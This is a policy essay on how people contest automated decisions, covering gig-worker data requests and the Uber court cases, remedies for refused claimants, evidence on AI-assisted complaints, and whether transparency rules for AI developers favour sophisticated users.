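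Most platforms treat their workers as self-employed, so labour law gives them little protection. In January 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined to treat all Uber drivers as employees (Eurofound, 2026). But the GDPR covers workers whatever their employment status. In *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, a ten-country report for the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, Gaudio and Nogarede (2025) found that workers rely on the GDPR most where labour law protects them least.

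### What platforms sent back

From October 2023 to September 2025, a research project called GDPoweR helped food couriers and drivers in five countries ask platforms for their personal data. The researchers ran workshops, often with unions, and supplied standard letters, which included a question about whether and how the platform made automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer (2025) compare the results in *GDPoweR*.

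| Country | Workers known to have made requests | Replies or data files that reached the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | At least 16 couriers | 10 |
| Belgium | 9 | 9 |
| France | Total unknown | 75 (61 from Uber drivers, 8 from Bolt drivers, 6 from couriers) |
| Poland | 12 | 9 |
| Spain | 35 (23 couriers, 12 drivers) | 10 |

Some workers did not share their files, so these figures are not response rates. The Austrian team, for instance, knew of no request that a platform had ignored. In Spain, though, platforms answered fewer than a third of the requests.

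Many of the replies were hard to use. Foodora in Austria and Glovo in Spain sent tables as PDFs, and some tables in such files ran to hundreds of pages. Several files from Poland and Spain contained no location data, which delivery apps need to work. Some Austrian workers received more data only after complaining to the data protection authority.

Platforms disclosed least about automated decisions. None in Belgium or France answered the question about them. Foodora in Austria, and Glovo and Just Eat in Spain, replied that Article 22 did not apply because people made the final decisions or because the automated decisions did not affect workers seriously enough. Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer doubt this, since platforms probably make hundreds or thousands of decisions a day about who gets a job and what it pays. Wolt in Austria was more open, saying that it assigns orders based on availability,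 location, vehicle and special capabilities, such as being able to handle cash.

### Fear of retaliation

A worker cannot make an access request anonymously. In all five countries, the researchers met people who would not ask for their data because they feared the platform would block them or offer them worse jobs. No team found direct evidence that a platform had done this. One French Uber driver noticed a drop in work just after making a request, but demand for rides changes for many reasons.

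The fear is reasonable even if platforms never retaliate, because an app can offer a driver fewer trips without dismissing them, and the driver cannot find out why. Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer could not estimate how many workers held back because of this fear.

Some workers had other things to hide. In Paris and Brussels, many couriers are migrants without work permits who use someone else's account, and a platform may ask for proof of identity before it answers a request. In Vienna, drivers described colleagues who worked 50 or 60 hours a week but declared 20 or 30. Other drivers were not interested because the app already showed them their trips and earnings.

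The researchers had more success with people who had some protection, such as works council members, or who had left the job or were about to. Workers whose accounts a platform had already blocked were often keen to ask, and in Belgium they made up most of those interested. One French driver, who made a request with a trade unionist's help, got his account back after a year and ten months. French unions also use customer reviews from these files to answer accusations of unprofessional behaviour, and use other records to argue in court that a courier is really an employee.

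Workers who still depend on the app are the least likely to ask for their data. A courier who suspects that the software underpays them may put up with it for years and request the data only after losing their account.

Wrongful deactivations may be common. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. The survey may have missed workers who were never reinstated and moved to other work, so the true share cleared could be lower.

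### The Uber and Ola cases

The best-known challenge began with ordinary access requests. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, organised the challenge for British members of the App Drivers and Couriers Union. The drivers could sue Uber in Amsterdam because its European headquarters are there. Digital Freedom Fund's *Secret algorithms and hidden data flows violating rights of “gig workers”* describes the litigation, which the fund helped pay for.

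In Brave New Europe's *The legal battle for Uber drivers’ data rights*, the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, describes four cases. The appeal court decided three of them in April 2023.

| Case | What the drivers wanted | District court, 2021 | Court of Appeal, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber data | Location records, ratings, performance data and an explanation of pricing and other automated decisions | Some data, but no finding of automated decisions | Assigning rides and setting fares were automated decisions, so Uber had to explain them |
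| Ola data | Similar information | Automatic deductions from earnings were automated decisions | Ola also had to explain its fraud scores and the profiles it kept of drivers' earnings |
| Uber deactivations | The reasons behind vague standard messages | Uber's staff had reviewed the permanent deactivations, so these were not automated | The review was little more than symbolic, so Uber had to explain |
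| Uber facial recognition | Reversal of deactivations | Four drivers won because Uber did not appear, and received about €100,000 in total | Not part of the appeal |

In the deactivation case, the appeal court treated Uber's decisions to block drivers as automated even though reviewers in Kraków had been involved. It did so because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side before blocking them. The judgment came eight months before the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling made reliance on software the test for credit scores.

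Uber and Ola also argued that the drivers were abusing the right of access by acting together with a union. The court rejected this argument and did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold the explanations entirely.

The drivers won, but Uber did not promptly give them what the court had ordered. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to two of them, and held the company liable for €584,000 in penalties. An explanation also does not by itself reopen an account. The Digital Freedom Fund quotes the European Commission calling the cases "prime examples of successful strategic litigation". That is a fair description of their effect on the law, but they came years too late for a driver who needed to work the following week.

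The court cases were a small part of the campaign. Worker Info Exchange (2021) reported in *Managed by Bots* that it processed more than 500 access requests in eight months for people working through Amazon Flex, Bolt, Deliveroo, Free Now, Just Eat, Ola and Uber. That is a lot for a small organisation, but the figure doesn't measure how many requests led to useful replies.

*Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance* (2023), a legal analysis of the district court rulings, points out that legislators did not design these rights for collective campaigns. A right to see one's own file suits a worker who wants to check a record, but Worker Info Exchange wanted to pool many drivers' files to work out how the software treated all of them and to give the union something to bargain with.

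### A fine after six years

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, filed a separate complaint against Uber in France in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. French and Dutch regulators worked on it together. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, the complaint led to fines of €10 million in 2023 for informing drivers poorly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the EU.

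The third fine, in August 2026, was €824,990,000 and concerned automated decisions. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's system temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud and blocked others, sometimes permanently, over low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human involvement in these decisions. Uber has stopped these practices and appealed against the fine, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber told Reuters its policies include human review.

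Drivers do not receive the money from a regulator's fine, so those who want compensation have to claim it. In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange's international foundation brought a large claim against Uber in Amsterdam, mainly for drivers in the UK and the Netherlands. According to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026), the foundation alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates work by solely automated decisions. Uber rejects this.

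An investor, Innsworth Capital, is paying for the case. According to Litigation Finance Insider, the pricing system has affected about 100,000 UK drivers. Such funders normally take a share of any winnings, so they look for claims with a large total value, even if each claimant has lost little.

### Other workplaces

Algorithmic management extends well beyond couriers and drivers. Gaudio and Nogarede cite a 2024 survey in which it affected the work of 42.3% of EU workers. Yet most of the workplace data protection cases they found in the ten countries concerned older issues, such as security cameras, work email and unanswered access requests. Outside the platform economy, they found hardly any cases about Article 22.

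Few workers complain about workplace data. In Bavaria, the data protection authority received fewer than five such complaints per 100,000 workers in 2024. Nobody knows how many workers there had grounds to complain, but it was probably more than that. In an OECD survey, 69% of managers whose firms used such systems said the software did not process workers' personal data, which Gaudio and Nogarede consider very unlikely. A manager who believes this will not tell staff that they have rights over their data.

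Authorities also differ in how they handle complaints. Italy's authority has investigated delivery platforms on its own initiative, while Austria's, which is short of staff, closes cases quickly where it can. France fined Amazon €32 million over its monitoring of warehouse workers, but in Germany a court overturned a regulator's order against similar monitoring.

Some employees, unlike the self-employed, can object to a system through their representatives before it is used. In Germany, Austria, Italy and Luxembourg, these representatives share in decisions about new technology. But only about 45% of German workers have a works council, and some councils do not use these powers. Unions can also challenge a rule in court, even when the records it is applied to are accurate. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised couriers who missed shifts, because it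 made no exception for illness or strikes.

### When is a request abusive?

The Commission proposed that the Digital Omnibus let companies refuse access requests that serve purposes other than data protection. This would make several of these challenges riskier, because companies could then refuse a request from a blocked driver who wants evidence for a tribunal, or from a union checking whether a platform pays the agreed rate.

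According to Social Europe's *The Digital Omnibus*, the Commission's proposal would give employers more room to narrow or refuse requests, including those that unions support. The Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment, and the European Trade Union Institute later studied how it would affect workers. The German news site netzpolitik.org summarises that study on its topic page *Digitaler Omnibus*.

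Employers reasonably complain that a broad request for personal data during a dismissal dispute can take days to answer, and that the employee may want to put pressure on the company more than to see the data. BDA's *Position paper on the proposed amendments to the GDPR* (2026), from Germany's main employers' association, explains that German companies could reject requests with an obvious ulterior purpose until the EU's Court of Justice ruled that they could not. But the law already deals with the worst cases, since a company can refuse a request that someone uses for blackmail (Verfassungsblog, 2025).

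Even under the Council's narrower test of abusive intention, a platform could present coordinated requests as an attack, as Uber and Ola did. A driver might eventually win that argument in court, as the Amsterdam drivers did, but would first need someone to pay for a lawyer.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives platform workers stronger rights than the GDPR, and its rules on automated decisions cover the self-employed too. Only a human may decide to suspend or end a worker's account. The worker must receive:

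- written reasons, at the latest on the day the decision takes effect;
- a contact person with whom to discuss it;
- a substantiated reply within two weeks of asking for a review;
- a correction or, if that is impossible, compensation when the decision has infringed their rights.

The rights to an explanation and a review also apply when software only supported the decision. National law can let a representative request the review for the worker. If facts suggest that a platform ended someone's contract because they used these rights, the platform must prove it had another reason. Workers who only suspect that the app is offering them fewer jobs will find it harder to benefit from these protections.

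Since 2023, agreements in France have required prior notice and human review of deactivations, and compensation for unjustified deactivations. But platforms still review their own decisions, and Rodríguez Fernández and Geyer note that the outcome of an appeal remains at the platform's discretion.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline*). The four were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, in Hungarian). Simet and Bacciarelli found that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company, so until Germany passes its law, a courier in Berlin has to rely on the GDPR and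 existing German law.

### Job applicants

Rejected job applicants often cannot tell whether a person read their application, while a blocked driver at least knows that something has happened. In the EU, an employer that rejects people solely by software must disclose this in its privacy notice, but need not mention it in the rejection email. New York City requires employers to tell candidates in advance that they use certain automated hiring tools, but candidates cannot tell from this notice whether a tool caused their rejection.

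Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with companies that used Workday's recruitment system. He suspected that software was rejecting him, partly because one rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she let the age claims go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies.

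In a lawsuit filed in January 2026, two job applicants argue that the scores Eightfold AI gives to candidates are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. If they are right, employers would have to give applicants a copy of the report before rejecting them because of it, and applicants could dispute its contents. Many more applicants would then learn that a score had counted against them.

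### Education or organisation?

The workers who used their rights successfully in the GDPoweR project were comfortable with formal language and patient enough to answer repeated queries. Education probably helps with both, but many couriers and drivers are migrants who already have more education than the job requires. Education also does not remove the risks that kept other workers from asking.

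A courier in Paris who has no work permit, rents a stranger's account and pays for it from deliveries has far more to lose by requesting a data file than a French citizen who delivers food at weekends and has another job. This is true even if both trained as engineers and could read the file equally well. Limited German or French is another obstacle, even for someone who writes excellent letters in another language.

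The evidence that organisation helps is stronger, though no study has compared workers of similar education with and without help. In Spain, couriers and drivers struggled to make requests from templates on their own, and the researchers had more success when they collected the workers' signed forms and sent them by post. Groups also brought most of the major cases: a union and a non-profit in Amsterdam, and a human rights association in France. Their members were still the "one-shotters" Galanter described, but the organisations could use what they learned from one case in the next.

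Help from organisations did not always work. A union in Vienna advertised a workshop to taxi drivers through Facebook, mailing lists and personal contacts, and one driver came. In Spain, most platforms did not answer requests that were sent centrally. An organisation can write workers' requests and read the replies, but it took court orders and regulators to make Uber explain or change what it did.

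It also cannot ask on a worker's behalf without identifying them. Some French platforms refused requests because they suspected a third party had sent them. A courier on a rented account could lose the job by completing the identity check, since the French agreements list account sharing among the permitted reasons for deactivation.

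## What helps people who would otherwise not challenge a decision?

A union can help a courier request a data file, but most people who are refused a loan or lose a benefit have no organisation to help them. Some remedies make one stage of a challenge easier for these people, and others can correct a decision before they do anything.

| Remedy | Stages it helps with | What the person still has to do |
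|---|---|---|
| Clearer letter | Learning of the right, choosing to act | Prepare and file the challenge |
| Pre-filled form or ready-made argument | Choosing to act, completing the process | Check it, sign it and send it |
| AI assistant | Understanding, choosing to act, completing the process | Ask for help and check the answers |
| Collective action | Choosing to act, completing the process | Register, or nothing |
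| Automatic second review | Every stage before the result | Sometimes supply missing evidence |
| Correction of similar cases | Every stage | Nothing, once somebody else has proved the error |

### Clearer letters and ready-made arguments

In Dallas County, Texas, letters persuaded many more homeowners to contest their property valuations. In *My Taxes are Too Darn High*, Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2020) describe sending letters to 50,394 households, chosen at random from the 78,462 in their trial. One version explained step by step how to file a protest, the local term for an appeal. The other also gave owners an argument to copy onto the form, which was that a similar home nearby had recently sold for less than the county's proposed value for theirs.

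Protesting is free, but only 8.67% of the households that received no letter protested. The letter with the ready-made argument raised the rate by 4.98 percentage points, after adjusting for letters that never arrived or went unread. Nathan and colleagues also estimated that an extra $100 in expected savings raises the protest rate by 2.14 percentage points, so the letter had about the same effect as $232 in extra savings. This is a minimum estimate of the dollar value people place on avoiding the effort of protesting, since a letter removes only part of that effort.

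These are average effects, so they don't show whether the least educated owners benefited most. Owners of homes worth over $500,000 protested in 42.0% of cases, compared with 8.9% for owners of homes worth under $100,000. If a letter raised both rates by five percentage points, the gap would still be 33 points. Nathan and colleagues suggest targeting such letters at disadvantaged groups, which could narrow the gap.

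The content of the letter also matters. In *Does Tax Avoidance Trickle Down?*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and Zentner (2025) found that telling owners how much they could expect to save affected their decisions to appeal, but telling them how often similar households appealed did not. Similarly, in a US experiment on the Earned Income Tax Credit, Bhargava and Manoli (2015) wrote to 35,050 people who had not claimed the credit despite an earlier notice, and more people claimed it when the letter was simpler or showed the amount prominently. Letters are less likely to help people who expect unfair treatment. In *Racial Inequality in Property Tax Appeals*, a survey experiment with Indiana homeowners, Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon (2024) found that both perceived discrimination and lack of information contribute to the racial gap in appeals.

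Help with the paperwork can achieve more than information alone, but it may not reach the people in greatest need. Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) studied about 30,000 older Americans who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received a letter and 18% of those who were also offered help with the application. The people who enrolled because of the letter or the help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without either.

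These trials were about benefit claims and property valuations, not refusals by machine-learning systems. They show that simpler procedures get more people to act, but they don't show that the least educated people benefit most.

### Remedies that need no action by the person

A review that happens without a request can help more people than a right they have to invoke, even if the review misses most errors. In the earlier invented example, 91 of every 1,000 wronged people in the better-placed group obtained a remedy, compared with 27 in the worse-placed group. If a second person reviewed every refusal and caught only one error in ten, 100 of every 1,000 wronged people in each group would obtain a remedy, and those whose errors the reviewer missed could still appeal.

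Even the automatic review in Medicare Advantage starts only after a patient or doctor has filed a first appeal. Reviewing every denial would be expensive, because at half an hour each, the 4.1 million denials of 2024 would occupy about 1,100 people full time for a year. Routine cases could also delay urgent ones. An insurer could limit automatic review to the most serious denials, and a benefits agency could keep paying people until their review is finished. The agency would then have to recover or write off what it paid to people who lose their reviews.

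A review also achieves little if the reviewer simply agrees with the software. Staff involvement was not enough at Uber or in Michigan's fraud cases. Reviewers may do better if they form a view before they see the software's answer, as participants did in the experiments on AI advice. An organisation can check its reviewers by giving them some decisions it knows are wrong.

Random audits, like those of refused unemployment claims, are much cheaper. If 15% of a simple random sample of 450 refusals turn out to be wrong, the true rate is probably between about 12% and 18%. But in a state with 100,000 refusals, the audit would identify only about 68 of the 15,000 people wrongly refused, so it alone would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

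For one person's challenge to help others, the law has to make the organisation look for similar cases once somebody proves an error. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to a single decision can uncover a systemic fault. Software can make the other cases easier to find, because a faulty rule produces the same error in each of them. A duty to correct them would also change an agency's incentives. In the earlier example of 100,000 unlawful debts, the first defeat would cost the agency A$200 million instead of A$2,000.

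This works best for a fault such as income averaging, which produced debts in the same way each time. It is harder when a machine-learning model gives too much weight to a factor, because that factor may have determined the result in some cases and barely affected it in others. The organisation would have to run the corrected model on every case and review those where the result changed.

Changing the burden of proof can also help, depending on when the proof is required. Under Robodebt, a rule that made the agency prove a debt on appeal would have helped only people who appealed. Requiring the agency to have evidence before it sent a bill would also have protected people who never opened the letter. However, where records were missing, some people would have kept money they were not entitled to.

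### Precise rules or general standards

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to contest AI decisions in the United States, alongside general regulation of AI systems. They model it on due process, the principle that a person should receive a fair procedure before losing something important. They classify rights to contest by whether the law sets precise rules or a general standard, and by whether it mainly guarantees a procedure or also gives people substantive rights.

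These distinctions help explain why some of the rights in earlier sections are easier to use than others. Article 22 of the GDPR is a general procedural standard that does not specify what evidence the human reviewer has to examine or when the decision has to change. The US procedure for credit file disputes is much more precise, with a deadline and a rule for entries the bureau cannot verify.

Precise rules help people contesting a decision for the first time, because they leave less room for interpretation than general standards, and arguments over interpretation favour organisations with lawyers and experience. But precise rules cover only the problems that legislators anticipated. The credit dispute procedure, for instance, does not cover faults in the lender's model. The procedure also gives credit repair companies a reason to dispute accurate entries in the hope that a lender won't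 reply in time. A right to contest decisions could combine rules and standards, with fixed deadlines and default outcomes for errors of fact and a broader review for objections to the model.

### Action without a named complainant

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them. The organisation takes over much of the work, but the person must first know that something has gone wrong, so a job applicant who doesn't suspect that software rejected them will not authorise anybody.

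The same article allows EU countries to let organisations act without anyone's authorisation. Most countries have not adopted this option in full, partly because courts in many countries traditionally hear only people whose own rights are at stake. Governments also worry that organisations will bring speculative claims against businesses, or that regulators will receive more complaints than they can handle. Some people may also not want an organisation they have never heard of to pursue a case about their data.

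These reasons for restricting claims are stronger for compensation claims than for claims that only ask a company to stop an unlawful practice. A court can rule on the second kind without examining anyone's file or deciding how much anyone should receive. In 2022 the CJEU accepted that national law may allow a consumer association to bring such a claim over data protection without authorisation and without identifying a person whose rights the company infringed.

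The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, lets approved organisations seek an order to stop breaches of many consumer protection laws, including the GDPR, without consumers' authorisation. For compensation, each country decides whether consumers must opt in or are included unless they opt out, but people living in another country must always opt in. The directive protects consumers, so a bank customer can benefit from it, but a courier contesting the deactivation of their account or a parent contesting a benefit decision generally cannot.

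Regulators can investigate without waiting for a complaint, as Italy's data protection authority did with delivery platforms. They can demand records that no individual would get. But many are short of staff, and the fines they impose do not compensate the people affected.

*Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a US law review article, proposes that affected groups should have their own rights to contest AI systems. A group of recent immigrants could then challenge a lender's model even if each member's credit file was accurate. Legislators would have to decide who may speak for such a group and what happens when its members disagree.

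### Do AI-written complaints get better results?

AI assistants can explain a refusal, find the rule behind it and draft a reply in minutes. The best evidence on their effect comes from complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about financial companies. These complaints cover problems caused by staff as well as by software.

Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analysed 1,134,512 of these complaints in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*. The share they classified as AI-written, using detection software with a strict threshold, rose from almost zero before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 to 9.8% by March 2024. After ChatGPT's release, companies gave some form of relief, such as money or a correction, in 49.3% of complaints classified as AI-written and 39.9% of those classified as human-written.

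People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so this comparison cannot isolate AI's effect. Shin and colleagues therefore used two characteristics of the complainant's zip code, measured before ChatGPT existed: how many households had internet access and how many residents spoke a language other than English at home. Both predicted AI use, so they could be used to estimate its effect if they influenced companies' decisions in no other way. After also accounting for local income and education, the type of problem and the content of the complaint, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points.

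The main weakness is the assumption that the two characteristics affected relief only through AI. Neither had a detectable link to relief in 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT. This supports the assumption but doesn't rule out other changes after 2022, such as complaint services becoming more active in some areas.

The same study's experiments give stronger evidence about the cause. Participants read real complaints, some of which ChatGPT had edited to be clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer compensation. Editing raised the rating by about 0.3 points among both the general public and people who had worked in finance. In another experiment, where the edited and unedited versions were of similar length, the increase was 0.17 points. The decisions were hypothetical, but the results suggest that better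 writing helps a complaint even when the facts stay the same.

A writing assistant can help people who write badly, but this is unfair to those without one, who may get less for the same problem. Shin and colleagues suggest that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau build writing help into its complaint form and check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike. Writing style could also influence software that reads complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) investigates this using consumer complaints to banks.

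Shin and colleagues' finding may not carry over to health insurance appeals, and the official figures cannot show whether AI-written appeals succeed more often. An insurer that requires a missing test result will still require it if the appeal letter is better written. An AI assistant could help by noticing that the test result is missing, but that is a different benefit from the one they measured.

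### Who gains most from AI help?

AI help does not seem to be confined to places with well-educated residents. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 687,241 CFPB complaints and estimated that AI had written or substantially changed about 18% of the text by August 2024. This is higher than the 9.8% above partly because they included later months and estimated the share of all text instead of classifying each complaint.

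| Area | Estimated AI-assisted share of complaint text |
|---|---|
| Fewer graduates than the state median | 19.9% |
| More graduates than the state median | 17.4% |
| Highly urban | 18.2% |
| Less urban | 10.9% |

In highly urban areas, the difference by education was slightly larger, at 21.4% against 17.8%. But these figures are for whole areas, and the people who complain in a less educated area may be its graduates. The figures also cover only people who complained.

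Shin and colleagues go further and call AI an "equalizer". Their statistical model suggests that, without AI, the people who used it would have been less likely than similar complainants to obtain relief. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of results, without data on any individual's education or income, so the study doesn't show that poor or less educated people gained most.

More direct evidence from a trial in Dallas County supports the opposite conclusion. In *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2026) gave 645 households a website with instructions, information about their property and evidence for an appeal. Half also received an AI chatbot, which 78% of them used. The chatbot raised the share who appealed without a human agent from 41.4% to 50.5%.

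The increase was smaller among homeowners with less education, cheaper homes or a minority background. These differences are imprecise because there were so few households, and *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* treats them only as suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened the gap. The households were also unusual, since the researchers sent 45,200 invitations to recruit them and few people who never open official post would have taken part.

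The chatbot's effect was 9.1 percentage points, nearly twice that of the earlier letter. But the letter's effect was proportionally larger, because it raised a low rate by more than half, while the chatbot raised an already high rate by about a fifth. The letter also reached people who had not asked for help.

People with the chatbot spent an average of 17 minutes on the site, compared with 12 for the others. Everyone already had the instructions, and the chatbot mainly helped people judge their own case, for example by working out which nearby homes best supported it. The conversations suggest that less educated owners might gain less because an owner who doesn't know what makes a good comparison may not know what to ask.

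This could also explain why the two studies differ. The CFPB study looked at people who had already decided to complain, and better writing made up for a weakness of theirs. The property tax trial looked at whether people appealed at all, which also depends on confidence and judgement. An assistant may therefore narrow the gap among people who complain while widening the gap in who complains.

### Confident mistakes

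An AI assistant can also make a weak case look strong. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, Lee (2026) reports that lawyers for mortgage companies have found invented citations and discredited arguments in lawsuits filed by people without a lawyer. These lawyers represent the other side, so their account does not show how often this happens.

British councils describe similar problems. Complaints to councils used to average about two pages, according to a Ukrainian version of a Guardian report (Сизов, 2026, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*). The head of an association of council lawyers says most are now ten times as long, and one ran to about 200 pages. Some cite foreign court cases or cases that never happened. The UK's information regulator has told public bodies that they must still answer information requests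 that contain such mistakes.

A chatbot's mistakes do most harm to people who cannot spot them. A lawyer can check whether a case exists, but someone who used a chatbot because they couldn't afford a lawyer may not know how. Even a well-founded claim can suffer if the official has to find one real error by the bank among 20 pages of irrelevant law. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but a person can still give a chatbot the wrong facts or leave out an important letter.

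### Better tools, new hurdles and longer queues

Better-off people can pay for more capable assistants, and for a lawyer who uses one. Levesque (2024) calls the second advantage "analog privilege", where wealthy people get human representation while others get cheap legal technology. The complaint data don't include which assistant people used, so we can't use them to measure how much the tool's quality matters. But in the Dallas trial, every household with a chatbot had access to the same one, and less advantaged owners still seemed to gain less, so free access to the best assistant might not be enough to close the gap.

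Institutions may also respond in ways that cancel out the benefit. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for more numerous or more complex requests. In 21 of the cases, governments had introduced AI tools, mostly for a single task such as detecting forged medical certificates. In 14, they had made it harder to submit a request. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japan blocked some internet addresses from a public consultation.

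Such hurdles are quick to introduce and usually work, but they fall hardest on people with little money or few digital skills, the people AI was supposed to help. A $30 fee will not stop a company from contesting its property valuation, but it may stop the owner of a cheap home who expects to save $100. Many jurisdictions forbid fees for welfare applications, but requiring people to appear in person can also deter those who cannot take time off work.

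Freedman (2026) argues in *Drowning in slop* that modern states rely on difficult procedures, often deliberately, to keep demand down. If so, some of the new requests come from people who had good claims all along but were put off by the paperwork. An agency that treats all the new requests as spam will turn these people away again. Law firms are also advising companies on how to respond. Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits* recommends assessing these suits early and consistently, which could settle good claims sooner as well as control costs.

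More requests can make everyone wait longer even if nobody adds a hurdle. Suppose a tribunal receives 1,000 cases a month and can decide all of them. If claims rise by 28% and its staff stays the same, 3,360 cases will be waiting after a year, and a new claimant will wait more than three months longer, which is hardest on people who have lost their income.

In UK employment tribunals, for example, the backlog of individual claims rose by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March 2026, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) reports a backlog of about 70,000 by the end of June, and says judges call the evidence of AI's contribution anecdotal. Schmitz and colleagues do not claim to prove that AI caused any of the increases they collected, some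 of which began before ChatGPT.

Longer queues would be easier to justify if people's chances of winning also improved. In Germany, some social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, attribute most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI. Schmitz and colleagues found that people there contest financially important refusals more often now that doing so is easy, but found no evidence that their chances of success have improved. If the success rate stays the same, more people will get a remedy, but more will also spend months on a claim that fails.

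Courts have begun to set limits. In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). A limit on length is fairer than a fee because it burdens a poor claimant no more than a rich one. An agency could go further and replace the open letter with a short form where people state what is wrong, what evidence supports this and what they want. This would prevent 200-page complaints and make polished writing matter less, and many people could fill in the form without an assistant.

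## Does governing AI through transparency favour sophisticated principals?

AI developers publish information such as the rules they want their models to follow, the results of safety tests and the number of accounts they have banned. California and the EU now require some disclosures by law. Transparency-based governance means holding developers and deployers to account mainly by making them publish or explain what their systems do. Like a right to an explanation, it achieves little unless somebody can use the information.

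A principal is a person or organisation on whose behalf an AI system acts and whose instructions it gives weight to. If a bank builds a customer assistant on a developer's model, both the bank and the customers who use the assistant are principals. A sophisticated principal has the knowledge, money, time or staff to use what the developer publishes. Someone whose loan application is refused by the bank's lending software is usually not a principal, because that software acts for the bank.

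### What developers publish and who receives it

Behaviour rules set out how a developer wants its models to act. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model, Claude. Both generally give most weight to the developer, then to the business that builds a product on the model, then to the person using the product. A business can therefore restrict what the model does for its users, but Claude should still tell them what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere.

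A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing its tests, known dangers and safeguards.

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days.

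The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Their developers must give technical documentation to businesses that build on the models, and to regulators on request. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. If developers of the most powerful models sign it, they also send safety reports and incident reports to the EU's AI Office.

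| Disclosure | Who receives it | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rules | Anyone | Users can complain publicly when a model breaks them; businesses can design products around them |
| System cards | Anyone | Businesses can compare models; researchers can look for gaps in the tests |
| SB 53 frameworks and model reports | Anyone, with some redactions | The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |
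| SB 53 incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | The state can respond; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary |
| EU technical documentation | Businesses that build on the model; regulators on request | Businesses can check that the model suits their product |
| EU safety and incident reports | The AI Office | It can investigate, and the European Commission can impose fines |

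Consumers can read the behaviour rules, system cards and safety frameworks, but none gives them a way to get a decision changed. Someone whose loan application an AI system wrongly rejected would find nothing about their case there.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that transparency favours sophisticated principals runs as follows:

- Using published information takes skill, time and money.
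- People and organisations have very unequal amounts of these.
- Those who use the information get better treatment.
- Their better treatment does not spread to everyone else.

If all four premises are true, publishing more information widens the gap between people who can use it and people who cannot. This could happen without anyone becoming worse off in absolute terms.

The argument is older than today's AI models. *Mistaking the Symptom for the Disease* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), an essay on consumer protection, argues that disclosure increases inequality when better-off consumers use it to get better deals or avoid harm and disadvantaged consumers do not. *Slave to the Algorithm?* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) warns of a related problem with explanations of automated decisions, a "transparency fallacy" in which the law gives people rights to information that most lack the time, resources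 or expertise to use.

The premise about unequal resources needs little further support. A large company can have a lawyer and a security engineer read a system card, and better-educated Europeans know more about their data rights. The other premises are less certain.

### Does anyone use mandatory disclosures?

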